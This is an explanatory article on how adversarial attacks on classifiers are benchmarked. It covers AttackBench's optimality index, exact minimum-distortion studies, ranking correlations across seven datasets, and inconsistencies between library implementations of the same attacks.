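AttackBench builds its reference curve from individual inputs. Its code wraps the model and counts every query, meaning every forward or backward pass. It stops any attack that exceeds the limit and keeps the best adversarial example from the whole search, even if the attack's own code would have returned a later and worse one. For each input $x_i$, the benchmark then takes the smallest successful change found by any attack in the pool:

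$$d_{a^\star}(x_i) = \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} d_a(x_i)$$

Plotting robust accuracy from these distances gives a curve that Scionis and colleagues call the attack frontier. The Attack Optimality Index (AOI) measures how closely an attack's own curve follows it:

$$\mathrm{AOI}(a) = \frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min} - \int_0^{\varepsilon_{\min}} \rho_a(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min} - \int_0^{\varepsilon_{\min}} \rho_{a^\star}(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}$$

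Here $\rho(0)$ is the model's accuracy with no attack, and $\varepsilon_{\min}$ is the smallest budget at which the frontier reaches zero accuracy. An attack that never succeeds within that budget has a flat curve, and the area under it is $\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min}$. The numerator is the part of this area that the attack removes, and the denominator is the part that the whole pool removes. An attack that matches the frontier everywhere scores 1, and one that never succeeds by $\varepsilon_{\min}$ scores 0. Cinà and colleagues introduced this score as "local optimality" and called its average over several models "global optimality". Scionis and colleagues later named the score AOI.

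The integrals are simpler than they look. An input that needs a change of size $d$ counts as correct until the budget reaches $d$, so the area under the curve is the average distance over all inputs, with any distance above $\varepsilon_{\min}$ cut down to $\varepsilon_{\min}$. The AOI then becomes a ratio of sums over the inputs that the model classifies correctly before the attack:

$$\mathrm{AOI}(a) = \frac{\sum_i \max(\varepsilon_{\min} - d_a(x_i),\, 0)}{\sum_i \left(\varepsilon_{\min} - d_{a^\star}(x_i)\right)}$$

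Suppose a pool's best distances for four such inputs are 0.02, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.11, and one attack in the pool finds distances of 0.04, 0.05, 0.08 and 0.11. The frontier reaches zero at 0.11. The attack's distances are below 0.11 by 0.07, 0.06, 0.03 and 0, which total 0.16. The same total for the pool's best distances is 0.21, so the attack's AOI is 0.16/0.21, or 0.76.

The most resistant input sets $\varepsilon_{\min}$ and can change the score a lot. If the fourth input needed a change of 0.51 instead of 0.11, and the attack still found the best change for it, the two totals would be 1.36 and 1.41. The AOI would rise to 0.96, although the attack's errors on the other inputs would be the same size. This leniency is partly intentional, as Cinà and colleagues wanted a lighter penalty when the model is very robust or accurate, because such a model is harder to attack. An AOI of 0.9 may therefore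 correspond to quite different errors in distance on a robust model and a non-robust one.

For a single model, the frontier can change the order of the attacks, but only through $\varepsilon_{\min}$. A and B from the opening table tie over the range up to 0.3. If a third attack that brought accuracy to zero at 0.2 were added to the pool, the comparison would end at 0.2 and B would rank ahead of A.

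### One attack per budget or one per input

The PEA and the attack frontier use the same pool but combine it differently. At each budget, the PEA takes the complete set of adversarial examples from one attack. The frontier can use a different attack for every input. Suppose two attacks need the following changes to make a model misclassify four inputs:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
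|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Attack B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Smaller of the two | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

At a budget of 0.1, attack A fools the model on inputs 1 and 2, and attack B fools it on inputs 3 and 4. The PEA can use only one of them, so it leaves the model with 50% accuracy, while the frontier leaves it with 0%.

Here A and B have identical curves, so both coincide with the PEA and get a perfect score, yet each needs nine times the smallest known change on half the inputs. The AOI would show the problem. If we add a fifth input that needs a change of 0.2 from either attack, $\varepsilon_{\min}$ is 0.2 and both attacks have an AOI of 0.5. (Without the fifth input the AOI is undefined, because all the best distances equal $\varepsilon_{\min}$ and the denominator is zero.)

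A white-box attacker with enough computing time can run both attacks on each input, check which results fool the model, and keep the smaller successful change. This attacker reaches the per-input frontier, so the PEA as written can understate what the pool can do. Sheatsley and colleagues' rankings aren't affected, because they depend only on the area under each attack's own curve. But anyone measuring a model's robustness should use the per-input frontier.

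### What the pool does not bound

Both references are limited to the attacks in the pool. If $\rho^\star$ is the true robust accuracy, which an attacker with perfect knowledge of the smallest changes would achieve, then at every budget

$$\rho^\star(\varepsilon) \;\leq\; \rho_{a^\star}(\varepsilon) \;\leq\; \rho_{\mathrm{PEA}}(\varepsilon) \;\leq\; \rho_a(\varepsilon)$$

An AOI of 1 means that no other attack in the pool did better, so a weak attack can score 1 in a weak pool. Sheatsley and colleagues say they measure optimality relative to the attacks they considered, not against provably worst-case examples. Even a large pool can be weak. All 576 of their attacks rely on gradients, so a defence that makes gradients useless could defeat them all.

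To find how far a pool's best result is from the smallest possible adversarial change, a researcher has to compute that change exactly. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) proved that deciding whether an adversarial example exists within a given distance is NP-complete for ReLU networks, whose only nonlinear operation replaces negative numbers with zero. No known method solves such problems quickly in every case, and exact searches have so far been practical only on small networks.

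*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) used a solver called Reluplex, which takes an input and a distance and either proves that no adversarial example lies within that distance or returns one. The researchers started with an example from the Carlini-Wagner attack and repeatedly narrowed the range of possible distances until it was less than 0.001 wide. Their network for handwritten digits had three layers and about 20,000 weights. They tried to turn each of ten images into each of the nine other digits, which gave 90 searches for every combination of network and norm.

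Under the ℓ∞ norm, 38 of the 90 searches on the non-robust network finished, and the exact minimum improved on the Carlini-Wagner result by an average of 11.6%. On an adversarially trained version of the network, 81 searches finished, with the same average improvement. Under ℓ1, the improvement was 6.3% on the adversarially trained network. Only six ℓ1 searches finished on the non-robust network, too few for Carlini and colleagues to draw a conclusion.

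They took these results as support for the view that gradient-based attacks come close to the best possible. But the results were averages, and in many individual cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's result. The attack had usually started in a direction that led away from the nearest adversarial example and then settled in a worse spot. A small initial step towards the true minimum was enough to make it converge there, but random initial steps did not help much, so restarting the same attack from random points may not close the gap.

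Unlike any pool of attacks, an exact minimum can also show whether a defence has moved adversarial examples further away or only made them harder to find. Carlini and colleagues compared the 35 cases that the solver finished on both networks. Adversarial training had raised the average minimum distance from 0.039 to 0.165, an improvement that would hold against any future attack on those inputs, but the minimum fell in seven cases.

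Marro and Lombardi made a much larger comparison, using a pool of attacks instead of a single one. They used about 2,250 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and trained nine small networks per dataset, with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters each. Some networks were trained normally and others with one of two kinds of adversarial training. The pool contained six attacks and plain random noise, and for each image they kept the smallest successful ℓ∞ change, as AttackBench does. They then computed the exact minimum with the MIPVerify solver. The whole process took about 45,000 core-hours.

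The table shows how much each attack's distance exceeded the exact minimum on average, with the stronger of two groups of settings. The Brendel & Bethge attack starts from a misclassified point and moves along the decision boundary towards the original input.

| Attack | MNIST: excess | Rank | CIFAR-10: excess | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 10.9% | 1 | 20.0% | 4 |
| PGD | 11.0% | 2 | 19.4% | 3 |
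| Carlini-Wagner | 17.5% | 3 | 10.7% | 2 |
| Brendel & Bethge | 18.5% | 4 | 508.7% | 6 |
| DeepFool | 21.6% | 5 | 6.1% | 1 |
| Fast gradient sign method | 44.4% | 6 | 31.8% | 5 |
| Random noise | 414.5% | 7 | 1,206.8% | 7 |
| Best of all seven, per image | 4.1% | | 2.2% | |

On both datasets, taking the best result for each image cut the excess to less than half that of the best single attack. If the pool overestimated every distance by 4%, the robust accuracy measured at a budget of 0.1 would be the true robust accuracy at about 0.096, which is a small error for most purposes. Settings that needed much less computing time, about eight hours on one desktop computer, gave almost the same pool results (4.7% and 2.0%). More computing time alone therefore seems unlikely to remove the remaining excess.

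An attack that does poorly on average can still improve the pool. With the lower-compute settings, the Brendel & Bethge attack exceeded the CIFAR-10 minimum by 51% on average, far more than most of the others. But removing it raised the pool's excess from 2.0% to 4.1%, because it found the smallest changes for some images on which the other attacks did badly. It might never have contributed under a rule that chooses one attack per budget.

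For all six network designs, the pool's excess was also larger after standard adversarial training than after ordinary training. In the worst case, one of the MNIST designs, it rose from 4.5% to 8.8%. Carlini and colleagues had seen no such difference in their 35 matched cases, where the excess was about 12% before adversarial training and 11% after. The larger study is better evidence because it covers more networks and thousands of images, though its pool also contained different attacks. If the pattern holds more widely, a pool will tend to overestimate the robustness of robust models slightly more than that of non-robust ones.

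Neither study shows how large the gap is for the networks people use in practice. Marro and Lombardi's CIFAR-10 networks classified at most 56% of unaltered images correctly. The researchers also left out images for which the solver could not establish the exact minimum, on average 12% for MNIST and 16% for CIFAR-10. Attacks may do better or worse on those harder images. Sheatsley and colleagues did not compare their pool with exact minima, so the distance between their PEA and the true worst case is unknown.

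### Comparing two rankings

The question of whether attack strength carries over becomes a comparison between two orderings. Sheatsley and colleagues rank the attacks by area in one setting, rank them again in another, and calculate Spearman's rank correlation. For $n$ attacks without ties, where $D_i$ is the difference between attack $i$'s two ranks,

$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i D_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Suppose five attacks rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on one dataset and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on another. Four of them move by one place, so the squared differences sum to 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Identical orders give 1, and a complete reversal gives −1. A value near zero means that an attack's rank in one setting is little help in predicting its rank in the other.

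In Marro and Lombardi's table, the attacks' ranks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 have a correlation of 0.43. Half of the disagreement comes from DeepFool, which moves from fifth place to first. This is weak evidence, because the table has only seven attacks and several of them, though not DeepFool, had different settings on the two datasets. However, because the reference consists of exact minima, the disagreement can't come from the reference being better on one dataset than on the other.

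Rank correlation ignores the size of the differences between attacks. BIM beat PGD by less than 0.1 percentage points on MNIST and lost to it by 0.6 points on CIFAR-10, so their order reversed although they were practically equal on both datasets. With hundreds of attacks, many such near-ties could produce a low correlation even if strength hardly changed. Near-ties do occur in the 2023 study. For example, the curves of the four named ℓ∞ attacks were almost identical on MNIST.

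An attack's excess can also change greatly without affecting its rank. When Marro and Lombardi switched to their less compute-intensive settings on CIFAR-10, the excess of Brendel & Bethge fell from 509% to 51%, but the attack stayed in sixth place.

A further problem is that a tester mostly cares about the few strongest of the 576 attacks, while the correlation covers all of them. If the top ten attacks reversed their order and the rest stayed in place, the correlation would still be 0.99999. If the ten best swapped places with the ten worst, it would still be 0.80. A high correlation is therefore good evidence that the two orderings are broadly alike, but it doesn't guarantee that the best attack in one setting is a safe choice in another.

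Sheatsley and colleagues checked whether chance was changing the attack rankings. They report that rankings were highly correlated across repeated trials, without giving the figure, and they use the median correlation over ten trials. If random variation had determined the order of many near-equal attacks, the rankings would have differed between trials. Low correlations between datasets are therefore unlikely to be just noise. The differences between attacks could still be small, since one attack may beat another by a tiny margin in every trial.

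### The shared design of the 2023 study

All the correlations in the 2023 study come from one set of experiments. Sheatsley and colleagues ran the 576 attacks on seven datasets, which they chose to differ in subject, number of features and number of examples.

| Dataset | What the model classifies | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | phishing and legitimate web pages | 48 |
| NSL-KDD | network traffic, for intrusion detection | 41 |
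| UNSW-NB15 | network traffic, for intrusion detection | 48 |
| MalMem | memory dumps of malware and harmless programs | 58 |
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 784 |
| FMNIST | pictures of clothing | 784 |
| CIFAR-10 | small colour photographs | 3,072 |

NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15 cover the same kind of problem with different data, so comparing them can show whether results carry over within one domain. MNIST and FMNIST have the same number of features, training images and test images, so differences between their results should come mainly from the content of the pictures.

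For each dataset, the researchers compared a non-robust model with a robust one trained against PGD. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, they used the training settings of Mądry and colleagues. For the other five datasets, they chose the settings that gave the best accuracy on unaltered inputs and adversarial examples. PGD is one of the 576 attacks in the pool, so every robust model was tested against an attack it had been trained to resist.

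Each attack ran for 1,000 iterations in each of ten trials. The vast majority converged in fewer than 100, so probably few ranked badly just because they ran out of iterations. However, some attacks need more computation per iteration because they use the full Jacobian. AttackBench accounts for this by limiting queries, while Sheatsley and colleagues also ranked the attacks under budgets that include computing time.

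The researchers measured budgets under ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and ranked all 576 attacks under each norm, including the 384 whose norm layer was designed for a different norm. For each norm and weight on computing time, the seven datasets give 21 pairwise comparisons, and there are seven comparisons between a robust and a non-robust model. Every comparison uses the same pool of attacks.

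## Why comparing single named attacks misleads

A paper that introduces an attack usually compares it with a few earlier ones and reports that the new one does better. Cinà and colleagues point out that these papers use different models, measures of success, code and amounts of computation, so their results can't be used to rank the attacks. An experiment on MNIST from the 2023 study shows that running named attacks through the same test solves only part of the problem.

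### One threshold for success

Sheatsley and colleagues measured the budget each of their 576 attacks needed to push a model's accuracy on MNIST below 1%, taking the median of ten trials. If an attack never reached that threshold, they recorded its budget as infinite. They compared attacks only within the same norm layer, which made three groups of 192.

DeepFool and FAB ranked 136th and 137th among the ℓ2 attacks, well below the Carlini-Wagner attack at 69th. The researchers admitted that the result confounded them, and they judged DeepFool and FAB clearly superior on the graph. Accuracy under those two attacks fell almost vertically at a budget near zero, while the Carlini-Wagner attack had only a moderate curve.

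Those last two ranks mean very little, because only 88 of the 192 ℓ2 attacks brought model accuracy below 1%. The other 104 all have the same infinite budget and could appear in any order. DeepFool is one of them, so on this measure it ties with an attack that never changes a prediction.

The budget needed to push a model's accuracy below 1% depends almost entirely on the most resistant images. Suppose attack P fools a model on 98% of images with a change of 0.02 and never fools it on the rest, while attack Q needs a change of 0.24 on every image. Q then needs a budget of 0.24 to get accuracy below 1%, and no finite budget is enough for P. If the threshold were 5% instead, P would need only 0.02, while Q would still need 0.24.

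AttackBench scores attacks by AOI, which measures how close they come to the best result from the whole pool. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, under ℓ1, Cinà and colleagues found that a version of FAB fooled the model on 97% of images and had an AOI of 90%. The one-step fast gradient method fooled it on practically all images, but its AOI was only 11% because it needed much larger changes. If attacks were compared by the budget needed to bring accuracy down to 1%, the one-step attack's budget would be finite and FAB's would be infinite, because FAB failed on 3% of images.

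A threshold can also exaggerate small differences. On MNIST, the four named ℓ∞ attacks had almost the same curve, with APGD-DLR performing slightly better at budgets above 0.2. The curves crossed the 1% threshold in that range, and APGD-DLR ranked 17th while PGD ranked 49th.

The failure of DeepFool and FAB still indicates a fault, since an attack with no limit on the change to the input should always succeed. A tester should report that fault, but separately from the size of the successful changes.

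### A small field of candidates

The same experiment shows the gap between the best named attack in each group and the best new attack. Budgets are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Norm | Best named attack | Its rank | Its budget | Best new attack's budget | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | JSMA | 30th | 0.17 | 0.10 | 41% |
| ℓ2 | Carlini-Wagner | 69th | 0.24 | 0.12 | 50% |
| ℓ∞ | APGD-DLR | 17th | 0.24 | 0.22 | 8% |

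If the ℓ0 budget is the share of the 784 pixels that an attack changes, JSMA needed about 133 pixels and the best new attack about 78. A tester who relied on JSMA would have overestimated how many pixels an attacker has to change. The ℓ∞ gain is small, about five of the 255 brightness steps in an image.

The 50% reduction is the largest figure and probably the least reliable. It is measured against a Carlini-Wagner attack whose fixed constant $c$ probably weakened it. The comparison also leaves out DeepFool and FAB, which looked much stronger than Carlini-Wagner but missed the threshold for inclusion. With a more forgiving threshold, the new ℓ2 attacks might have had no lead.

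JSMA was the best named ℓ0 attack in the study because it was the only one. Sheatsley and colleagues attribute its weak performance to its saliency map, since attacks with DeepFool's map or no map almost always did better. Other ℓ0 attacks already existed, including an ℓ0 version of PGD from 2019 and the Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN) from 2021, but the study's eight named attacks included neither. The 41% gain therefore shows that JSMA was a weak baseline, not that the new attack beat everything available in 2023. Under ℓ∞, where the study had four named attacks, the gain was only 8%.

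The winners also have an advantage because they were selected on the same dataset used to measure their gain. Taking the median of ten trials removes much of the luck within MNIST, but the attack that ranks first of 192 may still owe part of its lead to something peculiar to the MNIST model. Most of the new attacks were no improvement, so the benefit of a large pool comes from its few best members. Under ℓ∞, only 16 of the 188 new attacks beat APGD-DLR, and 57 of all 192 never got accuracy below 1%.

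### Several differences at once

Each of the three winners differs in three components from the named attack it beat, so even a large and genuine win doesn't show what caused it.

| Norm | Loss | Saliency map or preparation | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0: JSMA to attack 171 | identity to DLR | Jacobian map to none | SGD to Adam |
| ℓ2: Carlini-Wagner to attack 460 | Carlini-Wagner to DLR | drops change of variables | Adam to Momentum Best Start |
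| ℓ∞: APGD-DLR to attack 449 | DLR to cross-entropy | adds DeepFool map, drops random restart | no change |

The ℓ0 and ℓ2 winners both use the DLR loss, but those two wins aren't enough to credit DLR, because the ℓ∞ winner uses cross-entropy and beat an attack that used DLR. Similarly, the ℓ0 winner and the ℓ2 loser both use Adam.

The two attacks differ in three components, so there are six hybrids that mix old components with new ones. All six were in the pool, but the published ranking lists only a few attacks per norm, and the only hybrid among them is APGD-CE, which is APGD-DLR with the ℓ∞ winner's loss. It needed a budget of 0.29, more than either APGD-DLR or the winner, so the new loss alone made the attack worse. Without results for the other hybrids, we can't divide the credit among the three changes, and even with them it is sometimes impossible. Suppose an attack needs a budget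 of 0.24. Changing only the loss raises that to 0.26, changing only the optimiser raises it to 0.25, and changing both lowers it to 0.12. Each change alone makes the attack worse, so the improvement comes from combining them.

The four named ℓ∞ attacks allow a cleaner comparison, because each differs from the next in one component.

| Attack | Change from the attack above | Budget to get below 1% |
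|---|---|---|
| BIM | | 0.28 |
| PGD | adds random restart | 0.29 |
| APGD-CE | SGD to Momentum Best Start | 0.29 |
| APGD-DLR | cross-entropy to DLR | 0.24 |

The intermediate step suggests that the 17% reduction from PGD to APGD-DLR came entirely from the change of loss, not from the more sophisticated optimiser. Someone who compared only those two attacks might well credit the optimiser. This result is for one MNIST model and one threshold, and a different starting point could give a different answer.

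The same caution applies to a pattern Cinà and colleagues found among the best attacks in AttackBench. Nearly all of them rescale the gradient so that its size doesn't determine the step size, and none of the first-place attacks uses a fixed step size. The researchers conclude that reducing the step during the search helps. That is plausible, but these attacks also differ in their losses and in how they search for small changes. A better test is to swap one component at a time across many attacks, as Sheatsley and colleagues also did.

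### The same attack in different libraries

In practice, testers download attack code, and implementations of the same attack vary. AttackBench, presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, measured how much these differences matter. Cinà and colleagues collected 102 implementations of 20 attacks from six public libraries and the inventors' own code. They ran all 102 on five CIFAR-10 models, using the full test set, and 35 of them on four ImageNet models, using 5,000 images. One model per dataset had no defence. The others included adversarially trained models, one with a certified defence and one whose defence obscures its gradients. The researchers report 815 experiments, but the runs they itemise add up to 650.

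AttackBench allowed every attack at most 2,000 queries per image, which is 1,000 steps for a simple attack with one forward and one backward pass per step. Papers often limit the number of steps instead, which favours attacks that make many queries per step. AttackBench kept each library's default settings, except that it shortened the usual Carlini-Wagner search to fit the query limit.

Fixed-budget attacks don't look for the smallest change that fools a model, so AttackBench had to search for it. It doubled the perturbation budget after each failure and halved it after each success until it had seen both outcomes, then narrowed the range by binary search. It split the 2,000 queries across ten rounds, which left an attack like PGD about 100 steps per round.

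The table shows the leaders, with scores averaged over the five CIFAR-10 models.

| Norm | First on CIFAR-10 | Second on CIFAR-10 | First on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | FMN, 85.3% | σ-zero |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD-ℓ1, 90.9% | APGD-ℓ1 |
| ℓ2 | DDN, 92.9% | APGD, 92.9% | DDN |
| ℓ∞ | targeted APGD, 97.6% | APGD, 97.5% | targeted APGD |

APGD is short for Auto-PGD. Its targeted version tries several wrong classes in turn and keeps the best result. σ-zero is built for ℓ0, DDN adjusts the size of the change separately from its direction, and PDPGD is a minimum-norm attack that works with all four norms. Of these leaders, only APGD is among the eight named attacks of the 2023 study.

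Members of the AttackBench team helped invent σ-zero, FMN and DDN, and two of them wrote AdvLib, one of the libraries whose implementations did best. The scores come from measured distances and the code is public, so these connections aren't evidence of bias. But inventors know which settings suit their attacks, so independent replication would be useful.

Results often differed more between versions of one attack than between different attacks. In the table below, ART is the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, and Foolbox is another public library.

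| Attack | Dataset | Higher-scoring version | Lower-scoring version |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, ℓ1 | CIFAR-10 | original, 90.9% | ART, 26% |
| BIM, ℓ2 | CIFAR-10 | Foolbox, 88% | ART, 23% |
| APGD, ℓ2 | ImageNet | AdvLib, 95.9% | original, 36.2% |
| APGD, ℓ∞ | ImageNet | AdvLib, 97.0% | original, 39.1% |

The ℓ1 gap arises because ART starts Auto-PGD from five random points by default, while the original uses one. The extra starts use more queries at every budget, so the attack reaches its query limit before it has tried the smaller budgets. The 26% applies to five starts under that limit. ART's version isn't necessarily wrong, and five starts might help a tester with a higher query limit.

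On ImageNet, the original version of Auto-PGD used cross-entropy loss and AdvLib's version used DLR loss, so one name covered both APGD-CE and APGD-DLR. Cinà and colleagues identify the loss as the notable difference between the versions, but they didn't test changing only the loss. On CIFAR-10 the two versions scored about the same, so either the loss matters far more on ImageNet or something else in the code contributed.

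Some implementations of an attack use twice as many backward passes as they need to compute the same gradient. FAB and Carlini-Wagner both need the gradient of the difference between two logits. An implementation can subtract the logits first and find this gradient in one backward pass, but some compute a gradient for each logit and then subtract, which takes two. On the undefended CIFAR-10 model, ART's ℓ2 Carlini-Wagner attack used about 1,500 of its 2,000 queries on backward passes and scored 84.8%, while AdvLib's version split its queries evenly between forward and backward passes and scored 96.0%.

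Even the number of images processed together can change an attack's result. AttackBench normally ran CIFAR-10 images in batches of 128. In these runs, the TorchAttacks library's version of Auto-PGD made one forward pass and no backward pass, so it never used a gradient. With one image at a time, it matched the original version at 98.5% under ℓ∞.

AttackBench's results for that failed run are also inconsistent. On the undefended model, the TorchAttacks version had a success rate of only 5.2%, which by the definition of the AOI should give a score near zero, but the detailed results list a score of 66%. Scores for attacks that rarely succeed therefore need checking. The top of the ranking should be unaffected, because the leading attacks succeeded on almost every image.

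Other faults were easier to notice because they caused crashes. The original Brendel & Bethge code crashed unless every image in a batch had a misclassified starting point, and Foolbox's ℓ0 version of FMN crashed while fitting the change to its limit. An attack that runs to the end but finds poor examples is harder to catch, because its result makes the model look robust. On the project's website, Cinà, Rony and Pintor say that such errors may have inflated published results, though they don't estimate how many papers are affected.

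An attack with the same name can perform very differently across studies. DeepFool did very well on MNIST in Sheatsley and colleagues' 2023 study, but its Foolbox version averaged only 40.6% under ℓ2 in AttackBench, among the lowest scores. The two studies used different datasets, models and code. Sheatsley and colleagues gave their version 1,000 iterations, while in AttackBench the original DeepFool stopped after about 28 queries on the undefended model. Nobody has run both versions on both datasets, so we don't know which difference matters most.

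### The case for named attacks

Named attacks do have the important advantage of giving different papers a common test. If two research groups run the same code with the same settings, a reader can compare their defences directly. Adaptive attacks may find weaknesses that a standard attack misses, but because they are tailored to each defence, their results are hard to compare. Naming the attack also helps other researchers repeat a test and find its mistakes, provided the paper gives the library and settings too.

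A few named attacks are also consistently strong on image classifiers. Under ℓ∞, the original targeted Auto-PGD scored at least 94.7% on each of the five CIFAR-10 models, measured against the best results of all 33 implementations. Under ℓ0, σ-zero scored at least 96.7% on each model, though it was compared with only five other implementations. Older attacks can also be strong. BIM dates from 2016, and Foolbox's implementation of it averaged 94.6% under ℓ∞. A well-implemented Auto-PGD is a sensible choice for a quick test of an image classifier under ℓ∞, and the 8% gain in the 2023 experiment also supports this choice.

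However, an average can hide a serious weakness. AdvLib's FAB scored between 96.6% and 98.4% under ℓ∞ on four models but 0.6% on the fifth, which obscures its gradients. Under ℓ2, DDN and APGD both average 92.9%, but DDN was 7.6 percentage points ahead on the model with the certified defence, and APGD was 9.6 points ahead on the model that obscures its gradients. A tester who knows only the averages could pick the weaker attack for the model at hand.

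No attack in AttackBench reached 100%, so even the top-ranked attacks missed some of the smallest changes that others found. The benchmark covers only image classifiers. Cinà and colleagues list malware detection among the areas it leaves out, so its rankings give no direct evidence about which attack to use there.

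## Datasets and domains

Four of the seven datasets in the 2023 study by Sheatsley and colleagues are tables of measurements rather than images, so the results can show whether an attack's rank on images predicts its rank on security tasks.

### The seven datasets and their models

The phishing dataset covers 5,000 phishing sites and 5,000 legitimate pages. The researchers chose it because it has few features and little training data. NSL-KDD records connections in an emulated military network and derives from a 1999 dataset. UNSW-NB15, a later intrusion dataset intended to replace NSL-KDD, mixes real harmless traffic with synthetic attacks. CIC-MalMem-2022 (MalMem) has 58,596 examples, half from harmless programs and half from trojans, spyware and ransomware. Fashion-MNIST (FMNIST), one of the image datasets, was intended as a harder replacement for MNIST.

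The researchers gave each dataset its own network and training settings, modelled on publications that reported high accuracy. In the table, a convolutional layer applies the same small filters across a whole picture, and an epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Dataset | Features | Network | Optimiser | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 48 | one hidden layer of 15 units | Adam | 40 |
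| NSL-KDD | 41 | hidden layers of 60 and 32 units | Adam | 4 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 48 | one hidden layer of 15 units | Adam | 40 |
| MalMem | 58 | one hidden layer of 32 units | Adam | 180 |
| MNIST | 784 | two convolutional layers, then 128 units | Adam | 20 |
| FMNIST | 784 | two convolutional layers, then 512 units | Adam | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about a dozen convolutional layers, then 512 units | SGD | 300 |

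### How far the rankings carried over

Sheatsley and colleagues showed the rank correlations between datasets as shaded grids without numbers, so the table below gives their verbal descriptions of the correlations for attackers who ignore computing time.

| Norm | Among the six datasets other than CIFAR-10 | Between CIFAR-10 and any other |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | rankings carried over readily | no match |
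| ℓ2 | moderately | no match |
| ℓ∞ | much as under ℓ2, but almost perfectly from MNIST to FMNIST and from NSL-KDD to UNSW-NB15 | no match |

The rankings for phishing and MalMem matched the other non-image datasets somewhat better than they matched the images, and matched UNSW-NB15 best.

The agreement between datasets under ℓ0 may come mostly from a split between two groups of attacks. Only 192 of the 576 attacks have the ℓ0 layer, which changes a single feature per step. The other 384 usually change almost every feature in their first step, which uses up most of an ℓ0 budget on any dataset. If the 192 always ranked ahead of the 384 but the order within each group was random, the expected rank correlation between two datasets would still be 0.67. A tester choosing an ℓ0 attack would choose among the 192 and needs to know whether their order carries over to other datasets, but the study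 doesn't report a separate correlation for that group.

This makes the CIFAR-10 result harder to understand. If attacks built for the wrong norm also did badly there, its ℓ0 ranking should have looked at least roughly like the others. A correlation near zero would mean that even the coarse division between attacks built for the right norm and the wrong norm did not hold. That would be a much bigger change than one loss or optimiser overtaking another, and it could come from something peculiar to this model or to how the attacks ran on it.

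Under ℓ∞, the two pairs of datasets whose rankings match almost perfectly each share a subject, but the datasets in each pair also have similar numbers of features. The phishing dataset helps to separate these two explanations. It has as many features as UNSW-NB15, and its network has the same hidden layer, optimiser and number of epochs, yet the two datasets' rankings matched only moderately. NSL-KDD's ranking matched UNSW-NB15's almost perfectly, despite a different network and a tenth of the epochs. The kind of data therefore seems to matter beyond the number of features and the design of the network.

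However, the datasets differ in more than domain. UNSW-NB15 has 175,341 training examples, while the whole phishing dataset has 10,000. The phishing dataset also has only two classes, and with two classes the study's version of the DLR loss may give attacks no gradient to follow. That would lower up to 144 attacks in the phishing ranking for a reason unrelated to domain. The same fault would have been present under ℓ0, where rankings carried over readily, so the loss probably isn't the whole explanation.

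Someone testing an intrusion detector under ℓ∞ thus has some reason to reuse a ranking from another traffic dataset. But the evidence is a single match between two datasets, and the older one describes traffic from the 1990s.

### The number of features as an explanation

Sheatsley and colleagues attribute the unusual behaviour of CIFAR-10 to its large number of features. The next largest datasets, MNIST and FMNIST, have about 74% fewer.

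The number of features is one way a dataset could affect the ranking of attacks. With $n$ features and the same step size, a step from the ℓ∞ layer has $\sqrt{n}$ times the Euclidean length of a step from the ℓ2 layer. The ratio is about 7 for the phishing dataset, 28 for MNIST and 55 for CIFAR-10. An ℓ∞-style attack that overshoots by part of a step would therefore waste more of an ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 than on the other two, and could drop in the ranking there.

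However, that ratio quadruples between phishing and MNIST and only doubles between MNIST and CIFAR-10. The phishing dataset has 94% fewer features than MNIST, which by the researchers' measure is a larger gap than the one they use to explain the CIFAR-10 results. Yet the ℓ0 rankings still carried over among the six smaller datasets. If dimensionality is the cause, its effect must begin between MNIST's 784 features and CIFAR-10's 3,072.

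CIFAR-10 is also the only one of the seven datasets with colour photographs, the only one with a deep network and the only one whose model was trained with SGD, and its training ran for 300 epochs. All six comparisons with CIFAR-10 share this network design and training recipe. A problem with that model would affect all of them, so they are closer to one observation than to six.

A better test would change only the number of features. Shrinking the CIFAR-10 photographs to 16 by 16 pixels would give 768 features, almost as many as MNIST has. Enlarging the MNIST digits to 32 by 32 pixels and copying them into three colour channels would give 3,072. A researcher could then train one network design on both versions of each dataset and compare the rankings. Sheatsley and colleagues ran no such experiment, so their data can't separate the effect of dimensionality from that of the other differences.

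Marro and Lombardi used only small networks for both MNIST and CIFAR-10, but their attack rankings still differed between the two datasets. This suggests that rankings can differ between digits and photographs without a deep network, though they ranked only seven attacks.

The AttackBench results of Cinà and colleagues suggest that dimensionality has little effect on which attack performs best. ImageNet photographs at the usual 224 by 224 pixels have about 150,000 features, 49 times as many as CIFAR-10 images, yet the same attack came first on both datasets under three of the four norms. The evidence is weaker for the full ranking, because the original version of Auto-PGD fell far behind AdvLib's version on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10.

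The kind of data could explain the results at least as well as the number of features does. Photographs, simple greyscale pictures and network traffic may each have their own ranking.

### Changes that break the rules of a domain

An attacker who alters an image can set every pixel independently, and any combination of pixel values is still an image. In other domains, features often depend on each other. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, call these dependencies domain constraints and argue that an input that breaks them poses no risk, because a system that checks inputs can discard it without running the model.

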